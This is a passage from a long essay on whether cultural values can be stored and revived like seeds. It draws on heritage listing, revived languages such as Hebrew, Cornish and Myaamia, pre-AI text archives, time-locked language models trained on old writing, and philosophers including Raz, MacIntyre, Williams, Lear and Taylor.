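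Vimbuza, a healing ritual of the Tumbuka people in northern Malawi, illustrates the first worry. A person made ill by spirits dances to drums, often all night, while relatives and neighbours sing. UNESCO proclaimed it a masterpiece in 2005. Troupes also perform it on stage, where nobody is being treated. If only the stage version survived, a heritage list could still show Vimbuza as a living tradition, but people would have lost its standards for how to treat someone who is suffering. The folklorist Lisa Gilman found that people in Malawi disagree about whether Vimbuza is a treasure, since some Christians consider it demonic.

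UNESCO's defenders reply that the 2003 Convention aims to keep customs viable and lets them change. Smeets cites a declaration that experts adopted in Japan in 2004, which states that authenticity, in the sense used for buildings, is not relevant to heritage that people constantly recreate. The bodies that assess nominations object when applicants call a custom "authentic" or "unique".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks UNESCO freezes customs, but it doesn't answer Kirshenblatt-Gimblett's point that a custom on a list begins to serve the purposes of whoever runs the list. Smeets himself provides evidence for that point. He writes that in 2013 UNESCO put far-reaching proposals before a poorly prepared committee, which adopted them with only minor changes. The proposals redirected the Convention towards sustainable development, partly to strengthen UNESCO's position within the United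 Nations.

Her dilemma is less convincing, because many practices spend a long time between healthy and almost dead. Navigation on Satawal was in that state when the Hawaiians asked for help.

### Three revived languages

Researchers can use revived languages to study whether an old outlook returns with the old words, because older texts show what the words used to mean. Hebrew, Cornish and Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of North America, all went without native speakers for a time, but they left very different materials.

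| | Hebrew | Cornish | Myaamia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of everyday speech | About 200 CE | About 1800 | Mid-twentieth century |
| What survived | Scripture, prayer, law, letters and people who could write it | Mostly religious plays and verse | Dictionaries, stories and notes, mostly written down by outsiders |
| Start of revival | 1880s | 1904 | 1990s |
| Speakers now | Millions | A few hundred | A small number of families and learners |

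Hebrew was never entirely out of use. Jewish men prayed and studied in it everywhere, and by the nineteenth century writers were publishing novels and newspapers in it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schools in the new Jewish settlements probably did more to revive it as a spoken language, because the immigrants who sent their children there had no other language in common. In a census of 1916–18, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language.

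The revivers of Hebrew brought back most of its basic vocabulary and word forms. The sounds and sentence patterns of the modern language owe a lot to Yiddish and the other languages of its first speakers. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers the result a hybrid, though most people still call it Hebrew. The revivers also needed thousands of new words. They took the word for electricity, *hashmal*, from the prophet Ezekiel's vision of God, where it refers to a glowing substance.

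Old Hebrew words often returned with new meanings. In older religious writing *bitahon* meant trust in God, while in Israel it usually means security, especially military security. Many of the revivers wanted this change because they hoped to create a new, secular nation of farmers and workers. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, doubted that they could control it, and warned in a 1926 letter that the religious power in the language would one day break out against its speakers. Religious nationalism did later grow strong in Israel, but its supporters' religious education explains that better than their vocabulary does.

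The religious outlook had survived for some seventeen centuries among Jews who spoke Aramaic, Arabic, Yiddish and other languages. Some of the strictest communities opposed speaking Hebrew every day and kept to Yiddish. An outlook can therefore survive after people stop using its language every day, and reviving the language does not necessarily bring back the outlook.

Cornish, the Celtic language of Cornwall in south-west England, left its revivers much less material. Its main texts are medieval plays about the Bible and the saints. Henry Jenner started the revival with a handbook in 1904, and later revivers filled gaps in the vocabulary from Welsh and Breton, its closest living relatives. They had to work out the pronunciation from spellings, rhymes and a scholar's notes made around 1700. They also disagreed about which century's Cornish to revive, much as a breeder of honeyeaters has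 to choose which year's song to teach. By the 1990s revivers were using several rival spelling systems, and they did not agree on a common standard until 2008. In the 2011 census, 557 people in England and Wales gave Cornish as their main language.

The revival of Cornish brought back the language of the plays but not their Catholic devotion. Jenner admitted that the language had no practical use and that its literature was slight, but he thought people in Cornwall should learn it "because they are Cornishmen". In 1928 the revivers founded a ceremonial gathering of bards, modelled on a Welsh one that the poet Iolo Morganwg had largely made up in the 1790s. The revival has strengthened pride in being Cornish, which is a real value, but people did not need the saints' plays to learn it.

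In 1846 the United States government forced many of the Miami out of Indiana, first to Kansas and later to what is now Oklahoma. French missionaries had compiled dictionaries of their language around 1700, one with roughly 20,000 entries, and linguists had written down stories from speakers around 1900. David Costa worked out the grammar from these sources in his 1994 doctoral thesis. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, learned the language from documents as an adult, and he and his wife Karen taught it to their four children at home. The tribe now works with Miami University in Ohio, and children at its summer programmes learn the language along with games, plants and stories.

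The missionaries compiled their dictionaries to help them preach, so the entries probably cover sin better than some subjects the Miami cared about. Costa could fill some gaps from related languages. Speakers also make new words, and their word for "computer" means roughly "thing that thinks fast." Wesley Leonard, a linguist and a member of the tribe, says the language was asleep rather than extinct. He doesn't think people today have to speak exactly as their ancestors did to be speaking Myaamia.

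Grammar alone seems unlikely to pass on the old outlook. Myaamia nouns are either animate or inanimate, and the word for the sun is animate. A child can learn this rule without coming to see the sun as alive, just as a French child can learn that *table* is feminine without thinking of tables as female. The families and summer programmes may pass on more of the outlook, because children learn the words for relatives from relatives while doing things together.

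The Miami probably recovered more of their old outlook than the Cornish did, because they remained a community, with their own government and family ties, even without the language. But the evidence is mostly what participants report, and there is no survey of Miami values from 1700 to compare it with.

### Preserving through change

*Heritage Futures* (Harrison, DeSilvey and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of seed banks alongside heritage bodies. Between 2015 and 2019, its 16 researchers worked with more than 25 organisations, including the Svalbard seed vault, a project that freezes the DNA of endangered animals and a programme that documents endangered languages. They also visited museums, areas of rewilded land and a company that manages nuclear waste.

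Nearly all of these organisations said they were preserving things for the future. Few had thought about when that future would come or who would live in it, and most pictured it as much like the present. The nuclear waste planners were an exception, because they have to plan for periods of 10,000 to 1 million years. Discussing specific lengths of time with the researchers changed museum staff's ideas about what to keep and for whom.

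Harrison and colleagues conclude that much current conservation is unsustainable. They recommend keeping less, choosing it more carefully, and working with change, an approach they call "letting be" or "letting become". They warn against romanticising loss, because it often follows inequalities of power, and add that some aims, such as containing radioactive waste or saving a language from extinction, limit how much change people can accept.

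Their evidence comes from observation, interviews and workshops. They did not compare what happened to similar collections under different policies, so their conclusion is more a well-informed judgement than a finding. It suits living practices but not standards kept for comparison. It would favour letting the valley's grandchildren reinterpret their duty to take in strangers.

The book also describes a difficulty in UNESCO's case for diversity. In a 1952 essay for UNESCO, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss argued that humanity progresses when different cultures learn from one another. But as they do so they become more alike, so the exchange that makes diversity useful also reduces it. The same happens in the island model, where migration makes populations more alike.

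### Practices that people enjoy

People often keep up a practice without official help if they enjoy it. Contra dance is a North American folk dance in which couples in long lines follow figures announced by a caller. Its dancers usually insist on live music, although a good recording played out of sight would probably make the evening just as good. They want the musicians to belong to the community and beginning musicians to have somewhere to play.

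By contrast, many square dance callers bought record players in the late 1940s, and square dancing spread quickly to places that had no band. Contra dance grew out of the folk revival of the 1970s. Its musicians learned to adapt their playing to the dancers, so the music has kept changing.

Dancers have not needed to pay for live bands for decades, but they prefer this less convenient option. In the evolutionary model of people who stay independent of AI, their *c*, the disadvantage of independence, would therefore probably be close to zero or even negative. The same is true of Go, which people still play and watch although computers have long been better at it.

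Taking in strangers can be unpleasant, but communities can attach the duty to something enjoyable. At Passover, for example, Jews begin the festive meal by inviting anyone who is hungry to join them. However, the guests are usually already at the table, and the invitation is in Aramaic, which many of them don't understand. A pleasant custom can preserve the words of a duty for a very long time without leading anyone to take in a stranger.

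The values within a practice can also change while people continue to enjoy it. Contra dance callers used to call the two partners "gents" and "ladies". Many now say "larks" and "robins", so that anyone can dance either part. A dancer from the 1970s would recognise the figures and the tunes, but might be surprised to see two men dancing together without comment.

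## Text archives and language models trained on old writing

A practice that people keep adapting is a poor guide to what earlier practitioners thought. A young contra dancer, for example, needs an old recording or printed programme to learn that callers once said "gents" and "ladies", because those records stayed the same while the dance changed. Large collections of such records, in libraries, web archives and opinion survey files, are the nearest things to a seed bank for values. Researchers have recently begun to supplement them with time-locked language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date.

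### Text from before the chatbots

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website called Low-background Steel. It lists collections of text, images and video from before AI-generated material became common, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books.

The name comes from physics. *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors*, in Electronic Design, explains that fallout from nuclear tests contaminated new steel, so physicists building sensitive detectors looked for steel from before 1945, some of it from old ships. They can now use specially made stainless steel and titanium instead. Text may not recover in the same way. Fallout decays and physicists can measure how much of it a steel plate contains, but the amount of AI text is still growing and nobody can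 reliably measure how much of a web page an AI wrote. Writing from before 2022 will therefore probably remain hard to replace for longer than pre-1945 steel did.

Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in dozens of languages. She stopped updating it in 2024 because AI text had spread widely across the web, and she doubted that anyone had reliable information on how people used language after 2021.

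The most elaborate entry on Graham-Cumming's list is the Arctic Code Vault. On 2 February 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, copied every active public project it hosted. According to GitHub (2020), its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of film, in an archive built to last a thousand years. The reels are stored in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) gives the number of reels as 188 and reports that the vault also held copies of Wikipedia and of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. GitHub put a guide on every reel that explains in ordinary writing how to recover the data.

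Code contains few moral judgements, and Wikipedia's volunteers try to keep their own views out of the articles. A future historian may learn more about values from Stack Overflow, where users decided every day how patiently to treat strangers who asked naive questions.

The Internet Archive, a library that saves dated copies of web pages, covers far more of ordinary life. Swan's *Epochs of contamination* reports that it has indexed more than a trillion pages. A page it saved in 2015 cannot be the work of a chatbot. Unlike a seed bank, the archive can make exact copies and never has to grow a new generation. But an archive can disappear all at once. The Internet Archive suffered a major cyberattack in 2024 and had lost a copyright case over lending scanned books during the pandemic.

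### Surveys as dated measurements

Surveys measure values more directly than web pages do, because researchers choose whom to ask and put the same question to everyone. They also reach people who would never publish anything. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has included a question about whether most people can be trusted. About 46% of Americans said yes in 1972, and about a third did in 2018. The World Values Survey data that Jackson and Medvedev analysed ended in 2022, which makes them a good baseline for measuring any effect of chatbots.

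Polling of whole nations began only in the 1930s. Even from the surveys of 2020, historians in 2070 are unlikely to learn whether people thought it rude to let a machine write a condolence letter, because hardly anyone had thought to ask. Time-locked models might let researchers use old writing to answer new questions, as resurrection experiments do with stored seed.

### Training a model on the past

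An ordinary chatbot can imitate an earlier period, but its training data includes what happened next. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot "un-know" the war that followed. Instructions cannot fully remove this hindsight, so they train models without the later text. They hope to use these models to measure attitudes in periods before surveys existed.

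Their Ranke-4B models have several cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built the largest of the three, described in *Introducing talkie*. In the table, parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
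|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

People who train language models on old writing first need text that a computer can read. Luo and colleagues took 97.7% of theirs from books that Harvard's library had digitised and added parliamentary debates, scientific papers and court records. Scanning software makes many mistakes with old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine's team found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

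The builders then have to remove everything written after the cutoff. A scanned book may contain a library stamp, a modern introduction or later footnotes. Catalogue dates can also be misleading. Luo and colleagues traced one leak to journals that the catalogue dated by the year the series began, so volumes published decades later could enter the training data if the journal was founded before 1913. As a result, TypewriterLM had learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws.

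Old Chinese books are harder to date because the open collections give no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a much more careful second attempt, Liu searched the 12,262 remaining books for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four whole books appeared to be later than 1840, and one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

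Translations are a subtler source of later text. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled Polish text meant to end in 1918 and later found that it included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. A stricter rule that deleted every document mentioning a later year would have wrongly removed the record of a 1908 loan that ran until 1968.

### Teaching the model to answer

After this training, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. Developers normally correct this by training it further on thousands of sample conversations, a step called instruction tuning. People or other AI models write these conversations today, so training on them would bring present-day views into the model.

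Luo and colleagues therefore fixed the answers first. Each answer had to come from a passage written before 1913, using only words in that passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The AI model Claude Opus then wrote questions to fit 1,000 of the answers, and people reviewed the results. After training on these, TypewriterLM wrote questions for about 288,000 more. This method keeps out modern vocabulary fairly well, but an AI judge decided which answers or question-answer pairs to keep at both stages. If the judge favored mild or balanced passages, it could have shifted the model's moral outlook without adding any modern words.

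Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, which already resemble questions and answers. They then used ratings from Claude Sonnet and practice conversations with Claude Opus to improve talkie's replies. They admit this makes its behaviour less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

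To check a cutoff, researchers measure surprisal, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text.

Luo and colleagues measured language models' surprisal for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprisal is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. For example, a 100-character sentence with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a surprisal of 1 bit per character. In time-locked models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, surprisal began to rise for events around the cutoff, while in an ordinary modern model it stayed about level.

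They also asked the models to describe events and give the year. The best version of TypewriterLM on this test did both correctly for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and for one of 1,168 events after it. The low score on later events is weaker evidence that no later text leaked into the training data than it looks, because a model that fails on 94% of the events it should have learned would also fail on most of those that leaked in. Liu's surprisal test clearly showed where most of the Chinese sources ended, but none of Liu's tests on the model detected the later material that Liu already knew was there.

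Leaked events have dates, but Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 are harder to detect, because someone would have to draw out particular answers from the model and judge them. For example, a 1950s introduction to a Victorian novel might mention nothing later than 1880 and still treat the heroine's obedience to her father as a problem.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Even a model trained on nothing written after its cutoff date could misrepresent the period before it, and nobody alive can say how a Victorian would have answered a new question. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, addressed this by taking nearly all the correct answers from texts of the time. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records and novels. They avoided famous authors, whose work commercial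 models might have memorised, and looked for neglected perspectives, such as a formerly enslaved man's autobiography and books published in Bombay and Peking.

Each question describes a particular source. One asks for the view of a nationalist Indian historian, writing in 1922, on how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The historian gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an official colonial report of 1882 that credits Macaulay. Both passages are old, so a model has to tell the two outlooks apart, not just past from present.

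Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. For models whose inner workings are open, they compared the probability of the genuine answer with the probabilities of the wrong ones. They also let models write freely and had Claude compare the results with genuine answers. On the harder questions, they used many such comparisons to rate each reply, as in chess, on a scale where genuine answers average 90.

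| Model | Method | Filling a gap | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Probability (% correct) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin, trained on web text | Probability (% correct) | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | Probability (% correct) | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| talkie, tuned for conversation | Free writing (0–100) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
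| GPT-5.6 | Free writing (0–100) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing (0–100) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

talkie, the only model in the comparison that its developers trained from scratch on old text, led on probability. The lead is probably partly a matter of prose, because modern models often give a modern-sounding wrong answer a higher probability than a genuine old one. A small Qwen model with extra training on period text rose from 8.6% to 36.2% on filling gaps, close to talkie, although it had already learned from the modern web. A good score here therefore does not show that a model is free of later views.

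Commercial models were far ahead in free writing. Underwood and colleagues found that each 10 points between two models' writing scores adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring one. If that holds over the nearly 39 points between GPT-5.6 and talkie, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 about 69% of the time. The commercial models also used the source descriptions. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong ones, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

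None of the models was fully persuasive, and the commercial ones tended towards caricature. Their characters said "thee" and "thou" where real people would not have, and their women were too pious. A model that exaggerates how much the past differed from the present will make values appear to have changed more than they did, while leaked text will make them appear to have changed less.

The writing scores rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Underwood and colleagues think the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can criticise their own imitations rather than from models that have never seen later text. Such chatbots would suit a history lesson but would be much less useful to someone who wanted a sample of past opinion, since the imitation would depend on what the modern model had learned about the past.

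### Who and what is missing

Old text leaves out most of the people who lived at the time. By a common estimate, only about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820. Court records are one of the few places where poor people's words were written down. Luo and colleagues included records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, but these make up only 0.07% of their training text. Nearly all the rest comes from books in an American university's library, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that other English-speaking regions are missing. Göttlich and colleagues report a similar warning from a workshop on such models, that choices about which documents to keep and scan can reproduce colonial hierarchies.

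Training a language model on an archive narrows the record further, because the archive keeps a minority's pamphlet as its author wrote it, while the model mixes it with everything else. Underwood and colleagues note that this could make past writers seem more alike than they were. By the seed collector's arithmetic, if a model gave one answer in a thousand from the minority's point of view, a researcher would need 2,995 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and might then take it for a mistake.

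What people wrote about their values also differed from how they lived. Conduct books told readers to be honest and hospitable partly because many of them were not, and a model trained on such books will give the advice a high probability whether or not anyone followed it. Other records are better evidence of behaviour. Göttlich and colleagues describe work by Cummins and Noble, who extract religious language and economic information from British wills of 1300 to 1850 to distinguish sincere from nominal piety. A pious opening might be only the clerk's usual formula, but money left to the poor reduced what the heirs received.

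A time-locked model's answers are also hard to check. Chronologic works because somebody at the time had already answered its questions in print, but the main attraction of a time-locked model is that it can respond to questions nobody had asked. Surveys offer a partial check. Researchers could train a model on text up to 1946, ask it the questions from that decade's opinion polls, and see whether its answers match what people told the interviewers. A good match would give them some reason to trust its answers to questions the polls didn't ask.

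The wording of such a test would matter. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern common-sense test in the style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while a modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A 1913 model might give a strange answer to a question about "work–life balance" only because the phrase is modern.

### As a yardstick

Dated archives and surveys are already good for measuring change because their contents stay the same and other researchers can repeat the measurement. Surveys are better evidence of what people valued, but researchers can use archives to answer a wider range of questions about what people wrote.

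Time-locked models could eventually combine the two. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book varies by decade, country and kind of writing, though they say no model is yet good enough. A researcher could do the same with the sentence "a householder must take in a stranger at night" and its opposite. If the first were three times as probable, that would show that old books mostly recommend hospitality, but not that three-quarters of people accepted the duty.

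A model's cutoff date can also mislead. *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) reports the historian Benjamin Breen's point that 1930 is only talkie's cutoff and that most of its training text is older. Yet when Underwood and colleagues asked the conversational version to write as if from a particular year, its prose sounded on average about 13 years too modern, compared with 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

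Comparing two models with different cutoffs could hide a change if the later one also contains the earlier text. Suppose that 50% of what people wrote about strangers before 1913 supported the duty to take them in, and that only 20% did between 1913 and 1946. If the newer writing is a quarter of the later model's text, support in that text is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%.

The comparison would suggest a fall of 7.5 points when the real fall was 30.

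*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of models with monthly versions from 2013 to 2024, trained on a trillion tokens of dated web text. Kelly and colleagues built them for research in finance and the social sciences, where training on text from after the forecast date spoils a forecast. Because the series spans the arrival of chatbots, someone could also use it to look for a change in expressed values after November 2022. But the later versions were trained on web text that included AI writing, so a shift towards agreement could mean that people had become more alike or only that AI had written more of the text. Researchers would still need interviews to tell which had happened.

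### As a stock

AI developers can already use old text the way breeders use old seed. Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern models are trained on the web, and that training on something else may produce very different models. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Developers could train on this text if models that learn from one another's output become too uniform, although they would mostly recover the outlook of people who got into print.

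A reader can object to a time-locked model and get a reply, which isn't possible with old books. A student who has never met anyone who believes in strict obedience could ask talkie to defend it. It is unclear whether such a conversation could pass on the value or only information about it. The model's conversational style also came partly from Claude.

These stores contain values that their makers dislike, as a reserve of diversity should. Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to future public releases of their models, which is sensible for a tool that anyone can use. They would need to keep a copy without guardrails for research, since a 1913 model that cannot express the prejudices of 1913 gives a false picture of the period.

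Whoever keeps a model should also keep the scanned pages. Liu found that the first Chinese model contained twentieth-century material, and was able to rebuild it only because the books were still available.

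## Whether values can be kept as seeds are

Rebuilding a value from old books is harder than rebuilding a language model because the people who lived by the value knew more than they wrote down. Philosophers disagree about how much of a value survives in records, whether people can take up a way of life that has ended, and whether it is permissible to preserve a community for the sake of its values. Their arguments test the third premise, that people can hold values out of AI's reach without losing them, and the fourth, that people can bring those values back into wider use.

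### What a record leaves out

The simplest argument against a seed bank for values has four steps:

1. A seed contains the instructions for growing the plant.
2. A record of a value describes it but does not contain the judgement that people need to apply it.
3. People learn that judgement from others who already have it.
4. Therefore, once nobody has it, the record cannot bring the value back.

The first step is roughly true. A wheat seed will grow for someone who has never seen wheat. Not every seed grows so easily, though. Orchid seeds carry almost no food and in the wild need a fungus to sprout.

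Joseph Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2001) gives a reason to accept the second and third steps. Raz imagines John, who knows the bus timetable perfectly, and Jane, who is a good judge of wine. Anyone could copy John's knowledge onto a card. Jane weighs many things at once when she picks a wine for a meal, and even if she can explain each choice, she can't write down a procedure for making them all. Raz thinks that understanding a value is mostly like judging wine, and that people pass on this kind of knowledge through personal contact. In the invented valley, a good host can tell when a stranger wants company and when he wants to sleep. An archive could preserve the rule about taking in strangers but lose nearly all of that skill.

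Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) opens with a story about what might happen if only fragments survived. Simões's *MacIntyre (DV:13-15)* gives the story in English and Portuguese. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn the laboratories, and a new government abolishes science teaching and executes the remaining scientists. Later generations try to revive science from charred pages and instruments they don't know how to use, but almost nobody realises that the result isn't science. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston (a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off), and children recite some of Euclid's theorems like spells.

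MacIntyre hypothesizes that moral language is already in this state. He thinks that words such as "duty" made sense within a shared view of what a human life is for, and that modern people kept the words but lost the view, so they argue about war or abortion from premises they have no way to compare. If he is right, an archive of moral writing could preserve the words without the values, and a survey might not show the loss. For example, the share of people who call hospitality a duty could stay the same while "hospitality" came to mean good service in a hotel.

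The revivers in the story could test the fragments, since metals still expand when heated, and gradually discard the theories that failed. First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* compares the story to Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks spend centuries copying technical papers they don't understand. The copies are enough for scholars to eventually recover the lost science, because electricity still works the same way, and the scholars' successors build nuclear weapons again.

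People who revive values have less to test them against than people who revive seeds, but everyone still falls ill and loses friends, so readers can test an old text about grief against their own experience. It is much harder to do this with a text about how a vassal should address his lord.

MacIntyre's own remedy was a refugium rather than an archive. *After Virtue* ends with a call for local communities that could keep moral life going through a new dark age, and with the hope of another St Benedict, the sixth-century founder of monasteries. The monks who followed Benedict's rule also copied books, so their monasteries were archives as well as communities.

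### Ways of life that nobody can take up

People may fully understand a value and still be unable to live by it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams addressed such cases by distinguishing real from notional confrontations between outlooks. A confrontation between two outlooks is real if both are real options for the same group of people. An outlook is a real option for people if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without large-scale self-deception, and could make sense of the change by comparing the new outlook with their current one. If people know about an outlook but could not live by it, the confrontation is only notional.

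Williams gave the outlooks of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai as examples of ones that are no longer real options. Enthusiasts could copy the armour and the manners, but they would have no lord to serve and no peasants to feed them. He also noticed that members of a surviving traditional society can take up modern technological life, but modern people cannot take up theirs, however much they admire it.

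Williams concluded that calling another outlook right or wrong has little point when the confrontation is only notional. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture for King's College London, traces this "relativism of distance" through his work from 1974 onwards. The lecturer finds that Williams hardly changed the argument and considers it too compressed at an important point. Founders of a reserve need not accept his conclusion, but they should worry that some options are open in only one direction. A young woman from the valley can move to the city and live as people do there, but someone from the city can't so easily take up the valley's duty, which depends on neighbours who share the work and travellers who expect to find a bed.

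Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who lost their way of life within a generation. The Crow honoured warriors for "counting coups". According to an essay on the book in the magazine *The Point*, a man could count a coup by striking an enemy fighter with his bow or a special stick, taking a living enemy's weapons, or stealing a horse tied up in an enemy camp. The US government confined the Crow to a reservation in 1884 and outlawed tribal warfare, so stealing a neighbouring tribe's horses became a matter for the police. The chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story in old age but would not talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared, saying "After this nothing happened."

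In fact he had married, settled on the reservation and testified before Congress several times. Lear takes the remark to mean that nothing could happen any more in the sense that had mattered to the Crow. A young man could still touch somebody with a stick, but it would no longer count as a coup. In *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of Lear's book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) points out that the Crow's culture was gone even though many of them survived, so this was not genocide. A biologist's census would have counted the survivors without detecting the loss of their culture.

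Lear relies heavily on one remark that Plenty Coups made as an old man to a white writer, and Plenty Coups may simply have been grieving. Taylor's claim that the culture is gone also goes too far. The Crow gave up their Sun Dance in about 1875 and learned the ceremony again in 1941 from the Shoshone, another people of the region. A mourner in the old dance sought a vision to help him take revenge on the enemies who had killed a relative, while dancers in the new one seek healing and help for their families. The Crow recovered a ceremony, as the Hawaiians recovered navigation, by learning a related version from people who still had it, but its aim changed in the process.

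Plenty Coups had already tried to adapt an old practice. In 1921 he laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier near Washington. A warrior who planted his stick in battle marked ground he would not give up. According to *Radical Hope* (2009), a review that shares the book's title, Lear thinks that Plenty Coups was planting the stick at the tomb, and that he made the meaning of the practice less specific so that it could survive in a new setting. On this reading, the courage of a man who would not retreat became an ability to face danger well for the sake of something worthwhile, and later generations of Crow could fill in the details for themselves.

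Lear calls the chief's attitude radical hope. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Radical Hope* (2016), he describes it as hope for a good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. Someone with this hope would not ask for an exact copy of the old value, because they could not know what form of it people would be able to live by.

The Point applies Lear's idea to AI. Its example is merit, which tells people what deserves honour, much as counting coups did. If machines offer to do every task, doing one's own work may become a hobby, like using a typewriter, and people may no longer see why anyone took pride in it. The comparison seems too strong. The Crow lost the buffalo and the wars that gave their honours a point, while students are still free to write their own essays, and people still admire fast runners although cars are faster. Merit is in more danger where nobody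 can tell who did the work. The Point calls for places where people read, write and argue without AI, which would help with that problem. It proposes them as training grounds, not as sanctuaries where a few people study the concepts of a defeated civilisation.

### Values that outlast their practices

Raz is more hopeful about values whose practices have ended. By a value he means a form of excellence that things or activities can have, while MacIntyre and Lear are concerned with standards that people live by. Raz thinks that some forms of excellence come into existence only through a practice. The excellence of opera, for example, did not exist before people composed operas. But once such an excellence exists, it does not depend on the practice continuing. Greek tragedy is still excellent, though the practices it grew out of disappeared long ago. People may know such a value only from records,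 or forget it and rediscover it, and small groups of devotees sometimes keep one alive.

This seems to contradict the argument about missing instructions, but Raz distinguishes the existence of a value from people's access to it. He also thinks that values are pointless without anyone to appreciate them, just as a fruit's goodness is unrealised if nobody eats it. An excellence that nobody can reach would be useless as a stock. The fourth premise therefore holds only if records can restore access, and Raz's remarks on judgement and personal contact suggest that records often won't be enough.

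People can fill part of the gap by drawing on related practices. A director staging Sophocles can use what other theatre has taught them about acting and suspense, although almost all the music of the first performances is lost. David Costa similarly used related languages to fill gaps in Myaamia. If values can be recovered this way, an archive of them would be most useful while some related ways of life survive, and least useful after the general homogenization its founders fear.

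Some values do not depend on practices in this way. Raz's examples include the beauty of sunsets, and freedom, which people can have without anyone realising it. These values probably need a reserve least. But he thinks that freedom matters because of the particular pursuits it makes possible, and that people can pursue a general value such as friendship only through one of its specific forms. Founders who stored only what all cultures share would leave out these particular pursuits and forms, which are the most likely to disappear.

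### Whether anyone may guarantee a culture's survival

The members of a living community can teach one another, so no instructions are missing. Keeping a community going raises a moral problem that storing seeds does not, because the next generation may not want to continue its way of life.

Taylor made a well-known case for deliberately preserving a culture. His essay in *Multiculturalism* (Taylor, Appiah and colleagues, 1994) is partly about laws Quebec passed to protect French. French speakers and immigrants had to send their children to French-language schools, firms with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and shop signs had to be only in French. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the rule on signs, although it would have let Quebec require French alongside another language. Quebec then overrode the judgment, using a constitutional clause that lets a legislature do so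 for a limited time.

Taylor starts from French Canadians' wish for their culture to last indefinitely. A government could treat French as a resource, like clean air, and keep it available to anyone who wants it, but the language will last only if people in the future want to speak it. Policies for survival therefore try to create such people. Taylor thinks a liberal society may do this if it respects those who don't share the goal and protects fundamental rights, such as free speech and the free practice of religion. He does not count choosing the language of a shop sign among these rights.

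Will Kymlicka defended minority cultures on the ground that people need an undamaged culture to work out how they want to live. Charles Taylor replied that this perhaps justifies helping people who already live in a threatened culture, but not measures to ensure that it has members a century later. Founders of a value reserve would need an argument that also covers future generations, as Taylor's does, because they want somebody to hold the value long after the founders are dead.

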